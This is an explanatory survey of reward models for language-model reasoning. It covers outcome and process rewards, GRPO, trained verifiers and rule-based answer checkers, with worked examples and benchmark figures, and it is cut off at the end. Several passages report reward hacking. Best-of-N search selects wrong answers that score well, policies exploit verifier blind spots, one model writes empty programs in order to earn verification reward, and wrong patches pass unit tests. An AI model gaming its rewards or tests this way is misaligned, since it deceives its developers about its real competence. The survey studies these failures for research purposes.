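# Reward models for reasoning and open-ended tasks: outcome rewards, process rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

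## What a reward model is and what it can be trained on

A reward model is a trained model that gives a numerical score to another model's output. Developers of large language models use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model generates responses and the training algorithm makes those with high rewards more likely. This stage comes after pre-training, which teaches the model to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce written examples of good responses. Unlike pre-training and SFT, which need only text, reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, and for many tasks there is no obvious way to produce one. For example, a program can't score a condolence letter by comparing it with a correct answer, as it can with a sum.

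### The objective

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes generating a response as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), which is appended to form the next state. A *trajectory* is one complete response, including any written reasoning, divided into tokens or longer steps. The *reward* is a number assigned to a trajectory or to parts of it, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

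In practice the objective usually has a second term. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his 2026 course on post-training, writes it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses, so it grows when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

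The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives a wrong response nine times in ten and a right one once in ten, with a reward of 0 for wrong and 1 for right. At $\beta=1$ the right response rises to about 23 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$ it rises above 99.9 per cent. A response to which the reference policy gives no probability at all stays at zero, whatever reward it would earn.

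*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, includes an early result consistent with this picture of reweighting. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several of the model's sampled answers, but not the share of problems that at least one sample solved. The report suggests that this may be partly because training used a narrow set of questions and a plain sampling method, so the result may not hold for other training setups.

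The penalty matters most when the reward is a trained model. Such a model was trained on a finite set of responses, and as the policy changes, it produces responses further from that set. Pan and colleagues note that the reward model then has to extrapolate. A program that compares two numbers doesn't have this problem, and many developers who train on such rewards now leave the penalty out. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, drops it to speed up improvement, and Lambert reports the same of Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3. He also reports measurements from TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on $\beta=0$.

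### How the reward enters training and inference

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, turns rewards into updates by comparing responses to the same prompt. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses (64 in that work), each receives a reward $r_i$, and each then gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

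The update raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the policy generated the response. GRPO takes this rule from PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead.

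In a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the one success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) bases its reward design on this point. A reward error that adds the same amount to every response in a group doesn't change the advantages, but an error that reverses the order of two responses pushes the policy the wrong way.

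Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this method on grade-school mathematics, normally with N = 100. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as N grew to about 400 and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to a wide enough search finding wrong solutions that happen to score well. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, and here it occurred without any update to the policy.

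### One solution, two ways to reward it

A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 30 rolls loose, packs the rest in bags of 3 and sells each bag for 4 dollars. How much do the bags bring in? A model might respond:

1. There are 6 × 8 = 48 rolls.
2. After the loose sales, 48 − 30 = 18 rolls remain.
3. Each bag holds 3 rolls, so the number of bags is 18 ÷ 3.
4. 18 ÷ 3 = 5 bags.
5. The bags bring in 5 × 4 = 20 dollars.

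The right answer is 24 dollars, and the mistake is in step 4. An *outcome reward* is one score for the finished response, usually for whether its final answer is right, and here it is 0. A *process reward* is a score for each step. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar solution, with the error in the second-last line, and marks the steps before the error as correct and the last two as incorrect. By that rule, the baker's solution earns 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The score for step 5 is debatable because its multiplication is right and only its input is wrong, so a labeller who judged each step on its own would mark it correct. Anyone who collects process rewards has to decide beforehand how to score such steps.

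With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If other responses in the group reach 24, the update lowers the probability of the three good steps along with the bad one. The process version in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so tokens at different points in a response receive different advantages.

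An outcome reward can also give full credit to faulty reasoning. If the response had calculated 5 bags in step 4 and then written 5 × 4 = 24, its two mistakes would have cancelled out and the reward would have been 1.

### Reference answers, judgments and demonstrations

Whatever form the reward takes, the information behind it comes from people or from other models. It is of three kinds.

A *reference answer* is the known correct or expert answer stored with a prompt. The human work lies in writing and checking it. For GSM8K, the dataset used in their experiments, Cobbe and colleagues had human writers produce 8,500 problems with solutions, and after quality control they estimated that fewer than 2 per cent contained errors serious enough to break the problem. Each answer can be reused any number of times. They sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, which gave them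 750,000 labelled solutions without further human work. For code, a set of tests serves the same purpose. Checking only the final answer doesn't show where a wrong solution made its error, and it accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct number. Many tasks also have no reference answer that could settle whether a response is correct.

A *judgment* is an evaluation of existing responses, such as a preference between two of them or a score against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, often weighted. Collecting preferences takes time because people must read and compare the responses. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the annotators for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI released in 2022, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. That gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, but these pairs overlap so heavily that a reward model overfits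 if training treats them as independent. A preference shows which response is better, but not why or whether either is good.

A rubric score addresses some of this, but it requires someone to write the criteria and a judge model, a language model that evaluates each response, to run throughout training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses such a score in the same GRPO formula that takes a 0 or 1 in mathematics. The heart-medicine work discards prompts with fewer than four criteria, because short rubrics don't distinguish well enough between the responses in a group. A rubric doesn't cover anything its writer left out, and the judge model may also be wrong. Pan and colleagues note that language models tend to favour their own outputs and are sensitive to the order in which responses appear. Human annotators make mistakes too. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20 per cent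 of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators judged single steps of mathematical solutions.

A *demonstration* is a response written by an expert, human or model, with no score attached. Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations are easier to collect than preferences, but they also cite the cost of expert data as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning. Both claims can be true because much expert writing already exists and costs little to gather, while hiring a physician to write new answers is expensive. The larger difficulty is that a demonstration shows one acceptable response and no bad ones, so it doesn't indicate which features made the response good. The physician's answer may be good because it names the right drug or because it asks about allergies first, and its length may be incidental. SFT trains the policy to reproduce the whole text without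 identifying which features matter. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to identify them by inferring a reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best available, but many different rewards can fit the same examples.

### Two things called a verifier

With reference answers in hand, there are two ways to produce an outcome reward, and the literature uses the word "verifier" for both.

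An *answer checker* is a rule or a model that decides whether a response matches the reference answer $a^*$. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts the outcome reward from the prompt and the response alone. The checker computes $c(x,y,a^*)$, which is 0 or 1, and the ORM estimates $p(\text{correct}\mid x,y)$. The word "verifier" is used for both. The "verifiers" of Cobbe and colleagues are ORMs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses "verifier" for a checker that returns 1 if the response is equivalent to the stored answer, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses "rule-based verifier" for a checker that scores responses to questions that come with ground-truth answers. The term ORM also has more than one meaning. Lambert traces it to a 2022 paper and notes that some authors use it only for models that predict correctness at every token,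 while others use it for any model trained to predict whether a response is correct.

A checker and an ORM fail in different ways. For the baker's problem, a checker compares the response's answer, 20, with the stored answer, 24, and returns 0. It might wrongly reject "two dozen dollars", but a persuasive argument for 20 doesn't change the score. An ORM scores a solution from the text alone, so it may give a high score to a fluent wrong one. But it can also score solutions to problems with no stored answer, which best-of-N requires in actual use.

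Developers also use the checker's verdicts as labels to train the ORM. *DeepSeekMath* used a rule to judge sampled solutions by their answers, trained a reward model on those verdicts, and used that model to provide the rewards for GRPO.

### A proposal for covering every task

In December 2024, Zeng and colleagues at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a way to combine these kinds of training data. They were studying o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI attributed to reinforcement learning without publishing a technical report. They argued that extending such a model beyond mathematics and code depends on a general reward model. For tasks with standard answers, they suggested training an outcome reward model (ORM), then using reward shaping to build a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps, on top of it. Reward shaping is a family of methods for making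 a sparse reward denser, some of which provably leave the best policy unchanged. For tasks without standard answers, they suggested learning a reward from preferences or, through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from expert data.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper labels its views on o1's reward as speculation. Its authors guessed that o1 combined several kinds of reward, and that a PRM was more likely than an ORM for long chains of reasoning in mathematics and code. They had little to check this against. They set aside DeepSeek-R1 and other industrial models because the developers had not yet disclosed their techniques, and they conceded that there was no evidence that IRL had been used in large-scale reinforcement learning of language models.

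The parts can be tested separately, and some could fail without harming the rest. An outcome reward model has to rank solutions correctly on unfamiliar problems. Step rewards derived from it have to improve on the outcome reward alone, which is a separate test. A preference model has to keep tracking quality while a policy optimises against it. A reward inferred from demonstrations has to yield a better policy than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations to justify the added complexity.

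DeepSeek's R1, whose training method was published in January 2025, is a counterexample to the guess about process rewards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1 learned long chains of reasoning through GRPO without a PRM, using one reward for accuracy and another for correct format. This doesn't reveal how OpenAI built o1, but it shows that a PRM is not necessary for this kind of reasoning. It also suggests an option missing from the proposal, which is to have a checker supply the training reward directly where a reference answer exists, making the ORM optional.

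## Outcome reward models trained on known answers

Developers train an ORM on problems with stored answers and then apply it to problems without them.

### The training pipeline

Cobbe and colleagues described the procedure in 2021, and later ORMs broadly follow it. They first fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on written solutions to the GSM8K training problems. They stopped after two passes over the data because further training made the samples too similar, which left fewer problems with at least one correct solution among 100 attempts. They then had the generator produce 100 solutions per problem and labelled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Finally, they trained a second language model, the verifier, for one pass over the labelled solutions. The verifier is by default a copy of the generator, with two added parameters that convert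 its output for one reserved token into a score.

The usual loss for this training is binary cross-entropy. For $n$ solutions with labels $c_i$ and scores $r_i$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i\log r_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found a negligible difference. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used cross-entropy with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Without that balance, a verifier for a very strong or very weak generator could reach a low loss by giving nearly every solution the same score.

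Suppose the generator produces four solutions to one problem:

| Solution | Label | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

The average loss is about 0.30. Solution B contributes the most because its score is furthest from its label. The gradient of each solution's loss with respect to the verifier's raw output, before the sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1, is the score minus the label. For B that is −0.4, the largest gradient in magnitude, so training raises B's score and pushes it harder than any of the others.

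### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Let solution B be the baker's solution whose two mistakes cancel out to give 24. Its label is 1, so training raises the score. If the label had judged the reasoning instead, it would have been 0, the gradient would have been +0.6, and training would have lowered the score. The update therefore has the right sign for predicting whether the final answer matches, but the wrong sign for rewarding sound reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI study comparing outcome and step labels, acknowledges the same weakness in its own ORM labels.

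The harm depends on how often this happens. Most sampled solutions that contain "18 ÷ 3 = 5" will reach the wrong answer of 20 dollars and get the label 0, so the verifier still learns to associate this mistake with wrong answers. Cobbe and colleagues show a hand-picked case in which the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. The score disagreed with the label, but it was a fair judgment of the reasoning.

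Labels based on the final answer are less reliable when faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer, as it does when there are only a few possible answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy on a task that asks for a decision and the reasons for it, and scored every response with an exact check of both. When the training reward covered only the decision, it reached its maximum long before the reasons were right. The exact score barely changed, going from 0.73 to 0.71, while training on the exact check raised it to 0.87. An ORM trained on labels for the decision alone would have the same problem, because those labels don't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

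A verifier can lower its loss on a training problem by memorising the answer and ignoring the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this is why their verifiers didn't help when trained on only a small set of problems.

### A score at every token is an estimate of value

An ORM can give one score at the end of a solution or a score after every token. Lambert explains that in the second design, every token's target is the label of the whole solution. A good opening line may therefore be labeled incorrect because the solution later fails, but the same line also appears in solutions that succeed, and the loss averages over all of them.

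Suppose ten sampled solutions begin with the same two lines, "There are 48 rolls. After the loose sales, 18 remain", and eight of them end correctly. If $v$ is the score at that point, these solutions contribute $-8\log v-2\log(1-v)$ to the loss. The minimum is at $v=0.8$, the share that succeeded. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove the general result for squared error. For a partial solution $s$, the best possible score is

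$$v(s)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{solution } i \text{ begins with } s]\;c_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{solution } i \text{ begins with } s]}\;\approx\;p(\text{final answer correct}\mid s).$$

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the expected final reward from that state. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the value is the probability of reaching a right answer. The proof assumes that the score of each partial solution can be set independently. But in a real dataset a long partial solution rarely occurs twice, so the network has to average over similar ones, and the estimate depends on how well it generalises.

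The probability also depends on the policy that produced the samples. If a weaker model often got the division wrong, the same two lines might have a value of 0.5 under that model, although they are just as correct. A valid but awkward approach can score low because the policy rarely finishes it, and a mistake can score fairly high if the policy usually corrects it. The score reflects the policy as well as the solution until the last token, when nothing remains to be written.

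A search over partial solutions needs an estimate of each one's value. Yu and colleagues sampled several next steps, kept the partial solutions with the highest estimated value, and continued from those. They tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers arithmetically to make 24. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.7 per cent of the puzzles this way, compared with 11 per cent when it always took the most probable token and 11.7 per cent with a majority vote over 100 complete attempts.

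### What the first verifiers achieved

Cobbe and colleagues found that, when trained on the full GSM8K training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. They describe the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller system generated and scored 100 solutions per problem, while the larger one generated only one, so the smaller size was partly offset by extra computation at inference.

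They also found that a verifier that scores every token learned more slowly than one that gives a single final score, but it ended up better and was still improving when the other had begun to overfit. They suggest that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout the solution. Overfitting seems to explain much of the gap, because dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, brought the single-score verifier to about the same level.

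In another comparison, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics, rather than careful checking, to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

Such heuristics would help to explain why accuracy fell beyond about 400 samples. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that scores higher than any right one. A pool of 100 samples then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one such solution, a pool of 400 about 33 per cent, and a pool of 1,000 about 63 per cent. Enlarging the pool also helps less and less, because most problems that the generator can solve already have a right solution among the first hundred samples. Cobbe and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by taking a vote on the final answer among the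 top-ranked solutions. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions when there were 100 samples, and with about the top 30 when there were 3,200.

### Verifiers that write a critique first

A classifier must score a solution in a single pass. *Generative Verifiers*, by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, has the verifier generate text instead. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. This alone performs about as well as a classifier, or slightly better. Training the model to write a step-by-step critique before it answers improves performance more. The final score is then the average probability of "Yes" over 32 sampled critiques.

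Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the training critiques. The researchers discarded critiques with a wrong verdict, but a blind guess is right half the time, so they also put a reference solution in the critique prompt to make errors easier to find. They did not give the verifier the reference solution, so it could work without one.

In one example, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each before a discount. The solution overlooks the word "each" and counts the price of only one. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the verifier that writes critiques found the error and gave it 0.0015. Choosing the best of several solutions with this verifier raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on the full GSM8K test set from 73 to 93.4 per cent.

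The critique-writing verifier's advantage over the classifier grew with problem difficulty. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained both only on grade-school problems, then tested them on harder material. The critique-writing verifier outscored the classifier by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it matched the classifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

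*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds tools and a backward pass. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The backward pass starts from the conclusion and checks whether it satisfies the problem's conditions. In each pass, the model plans its checks, carries them out with up to three calls to a Python interpreter, and outputs "True" or "False". The score is the average probability of "True" across the two passes.

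They trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to do both. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a language model write sample verifications and kept 15,000 whose verdicts matched the known labels. They then trained the model with GRPO on 50,000 more samples, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the known label and −1 when it didn't.

For the main test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose from the same 128. MATH500 is a sample of 500 MATH problems, Gaokao2023 consists of Chinese university entrance questions, and AIME 2024 is an American competition. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

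| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted as a judge | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one score per response | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a score per step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| *AgentV-RL* verifier, 4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline 25.2-point lead over outcome reward models is the verifier's lead on MATH500 over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which scored 53.8. Its lead over the best model in that category is 23.6 points. The models in that category learned from preferences between responses, not from known answers, so the figure is little evidence of how a tool-using verifier compares with an ORM like Cobbe's. A fairer baseline is Qwen3-4B, the model the verifier started from. The verifier leads it by 6.6 points on MATH500 and by 16.6 points, or five problems out of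 30, on AIME. Without the Python interpreter, the verifier scores 77.4 on MATH500, so tools account for only 1.6 points there.

The method also uses many more tokens than the plain judge, averaging about 8,300 per solution against 2,600. Scoring 128 solutions therefore takes more than a million tokens per problem.

Other work from 2026 reports gains of similar size from selection. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) raises accuracy from 71.5 to 90.0 per cent on AIME and from 52.0 to 73.3 per cent on HMMT, another mathematics competition. It also raises accuracy from 23.5 to 33.0 per cent on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of faults in real software projects. Selection doesn't always help this much. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested a generative verifier on translations of problems into a formal language. Across a benchmark, the verifier was far better than a classifier at separating good translations from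 bad ones. But when it had to pick one of eight candidates from pools containing both, it chose correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a random pick.

### Why train a model if the answer is known?

There is usually no good reason to use an outcome reward model (ORM) during reinforcement learning on problems with stored answers. An ORM's score estimates the checker's verdict, so it adds nothing about correctness when the verdict itself is available. It does rank responses that have the same verdict. Suppose four responses are all wrong and the ORM scores them 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a checker, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. With the ORM, GRPO makes the response that scored 0.6 more likely. That may help if this response is nearly right, but a high ORM score doesn't guarantee that it is.

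In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with PPO, once with the checker's verdict alone and once with an ORM's score added to it. Accuracy and response length changed in much the same way in both runs, and adding the score brought no improvement. They hypothesize that the ORM added no information to the checker's verdict. The experiment covers only one small model and one dataset. Gao and colleagues also point out that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a strong family of models, did use an ORM in training, but that nobody had published an analysis isolating its effect.

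An ORM is much easier to justify at inference, when a user brings a problem with no stored answer. Majority voting, the obvious alternative, fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) identifies problems where most sampled answers are wrong as those where a verifier is most valuable. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), replacing an untrained verifier with a trained one raised the share of software issues resolved from 31.9 to 36.5 per cent, with the same model writing the candidate repairs.

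An ORM can also save time when a reliable check exists but is slow, such as a long test suite or an expert's review. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses a reward model to decide which candidates to check first. The saving depends on $h(r)=\Pr(\text{passes the check}\mid\text{score } r)$. If one candidate in ten passes but half of those with high scores do, checking the high scorers first cuts the expected number of checks from ten to about two. The ORM's errors can then lead to extra checks, but they can't make a wrong response count as right.

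### When the policy moves away from the training data

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which causes two separate problems for an ORM. First, the chance that a partial solution ends correctly under the old policy may not be right for the new one, even if the text is identical. Second, if the ORM learned shortcuts that worked on the old policy's mistakes, it may miss new kinds of mistakes. Pan and colleagues note that even small changes in wording produce text outside the training data, which helps to explain why scores can vary between near-identical responses.

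*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* measures the second problem in steps. Its trained verifier rejected 91 per cent of wrong programs whose errors came from the same operations as its training data. The rejection rate fell to 84 per cent for held-out operations, 79 per cent for programs from an excluded generator, and 74 per cent for faulty repairs from independent systems. The issues stayed the same, so harder problems can't explain the decline. The verifier still accepted 78 per cent of correct alternatives on the independent repairs, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

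Those wrong programs were unfamiliar, but nobody had optimised them to score well with the verifier. Reinforcement learning against an ORM optimises for a high score, so it favours whatever mistakes the ORM fails to detect. In experiments on an artificial sequence task, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) measured a verifier's accuracy on outputs from the original policy and from a policy trained against the verifier, and found that accuracy was poor on the trained policy's outputs.

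The best-of-N results for *AgentV-RL* don't test for this, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote both the training and the test solutions. In a smaller experiment in the paper, the verifier judged responses from a different model, Qwen3-8B, to programming problems and to questions that require several facts. It was right 71 per cent of the time on the programs and 66 per cent on the questions, compared with 57 and 40 per cent for the model it was trained from. Its gains therefore carry over to another policy and other subjects, though it still misjudges about a third of the responses.

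A direct remedy is to keep training the verifier on the current policy's output. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them, using the same fresh samples for both tasks. Sharing a model allows a new form of reward hacking. If the verification task includes pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model can earn reward by writing empty programs and then correctly marking them as failures. The method also relies on tests to label every new sample, so it can't keep the ORM up to date with the policy on problems without tests or stored answers.

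## Checkers that compare an answer with a reference

A checker has a reference answer, unlike an outcome reward model (ORM), but it still has to recognise a correct answer in whatever form the policy writes it. Checkers often fail at this, and how much these errors harm training depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Matching by rule

A rule-based checker for mathematics extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the prompt told the policy to use. It then normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces and units, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes tests that use string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic comparison, which can establish that 12/36 equals 1/3. If the baker's solution ended with "24.00 dollars" in a box, the checker would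 reduce this to 24.00, compare it with 24 and return 1. For code, the checker runs a set of tests on the program and returns 1 if they all pass.

Such rules only cover the forms that a programmer anticipated. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, give three right answers that a rule-based checker rejected:

| Question | Reference answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in pushing a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |
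| Equation of a line in space | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |
| Partial pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |

A joule is a newton-metre, so the first response is exactly right. The others differ from the reference only in notation, wording and an extra digit.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99 per cent of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers accepted only 86 per cent of the right answers. That share, the *recall*, fell to 78 per cent on the most difficult dataset. On general science questions, one of the checkers had a recall of only 47 per cent. Recall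 was also lower on stronger models' responses, because these models solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match.

A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a setup that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

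Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers, because a wrong program can pass every test written for the task. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Adding tests doesn't always help. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9 per cent of those tests rejected the correct patch.

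### Language models as checkers

A language model can read the reference and the response together and decide whether they agree. This is usually easier than judging the response without a reference, and different models tend to reach the same verdict. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 in other subjects.

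They used this to extend reinforcement learning to subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Their data consisted of 773,000 question-and-answer pairs from school mathematics and 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects. The exam questions were multiple choice, so they removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer. They estimated that only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems and 45.4 per cent of the exam questions have a single numerical term as the answer, which a rule could check.

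Running a 72-billion-parameter checker on every response takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a smaller one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 of the questions, using the large model to judge each response, and then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting 160,000 judgments. The small checker takes the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response as input. Its reward is either a yes-or-no verdict or the probability it assigns to "yes".

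Finally, they trained new policies from Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 other questions from each dataset. The figures below are percentages of test questions answered correctly after training with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt:

| Training reward | School mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 58.5 | 26.3 |
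| 72B checker, yes or no | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| 7B checker, yes or no | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| 7B checker, probability | 62.9 | 30.0 |

The gap widened with more data. When Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent with the 7B checker but fell from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent with the rule.

This comparison probably makes the model-based checkers look better than they are. The rule only tested whether the reference text appeared in the response, and a policy could rarely reproduce the mathematics references exactly because they averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level. The 72B model also graded the final test, and the small checker had been trained on that model's judgments.

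Ma and colleagues started from about 5 million instructions collected from the web and used Google's Gemini models to pick out questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini then attempted each question eight times, and the researchers discarded the questions it always or never got right. This left about 230,000 questions in subjects including physics, chemistry and finance. They trained a checker with 1.5 billion parameters on Gemini's judgments of its own attempts. The checker takes the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and writes out its reasoning before returning true or false.

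On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7 to 58.9 per cent and Qwen2.5-14B from 53.3 to 66.6. Much of this gain comes from the questions and the reinforcement learning, not from the checker. In a separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 51.6 per cent to 58.1 after 120 steps with a rule-based checker and to 60.1 with the model-based one, so the rule-based run achieved about three quarters of the model-based run's gain.

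Many developers use both rules and language models to check answers. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a language model reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. This raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent and added 25.7 per cent to the training time. *TinyV* (2025) uses the same arrangement with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker. Gupta and Joshi report that it gains 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each step take 6 per cent longer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) drops the checker and rewards the policy according to the probability it gives to the reference answer.

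### Errors at a constant rate

The gap between the two runs in *General-Reasoner* is surprisingly small, given how much the rule-based checker missed. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2 per cent and the trained checker accepted 78.7 per cent. A short calculation helps explain why a policy can still learn from a checker that misses so many.

Let $r^*$ be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the checker's reward. The false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that it rejects a right one. If these rates are the same for every prompt and response, then, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show,

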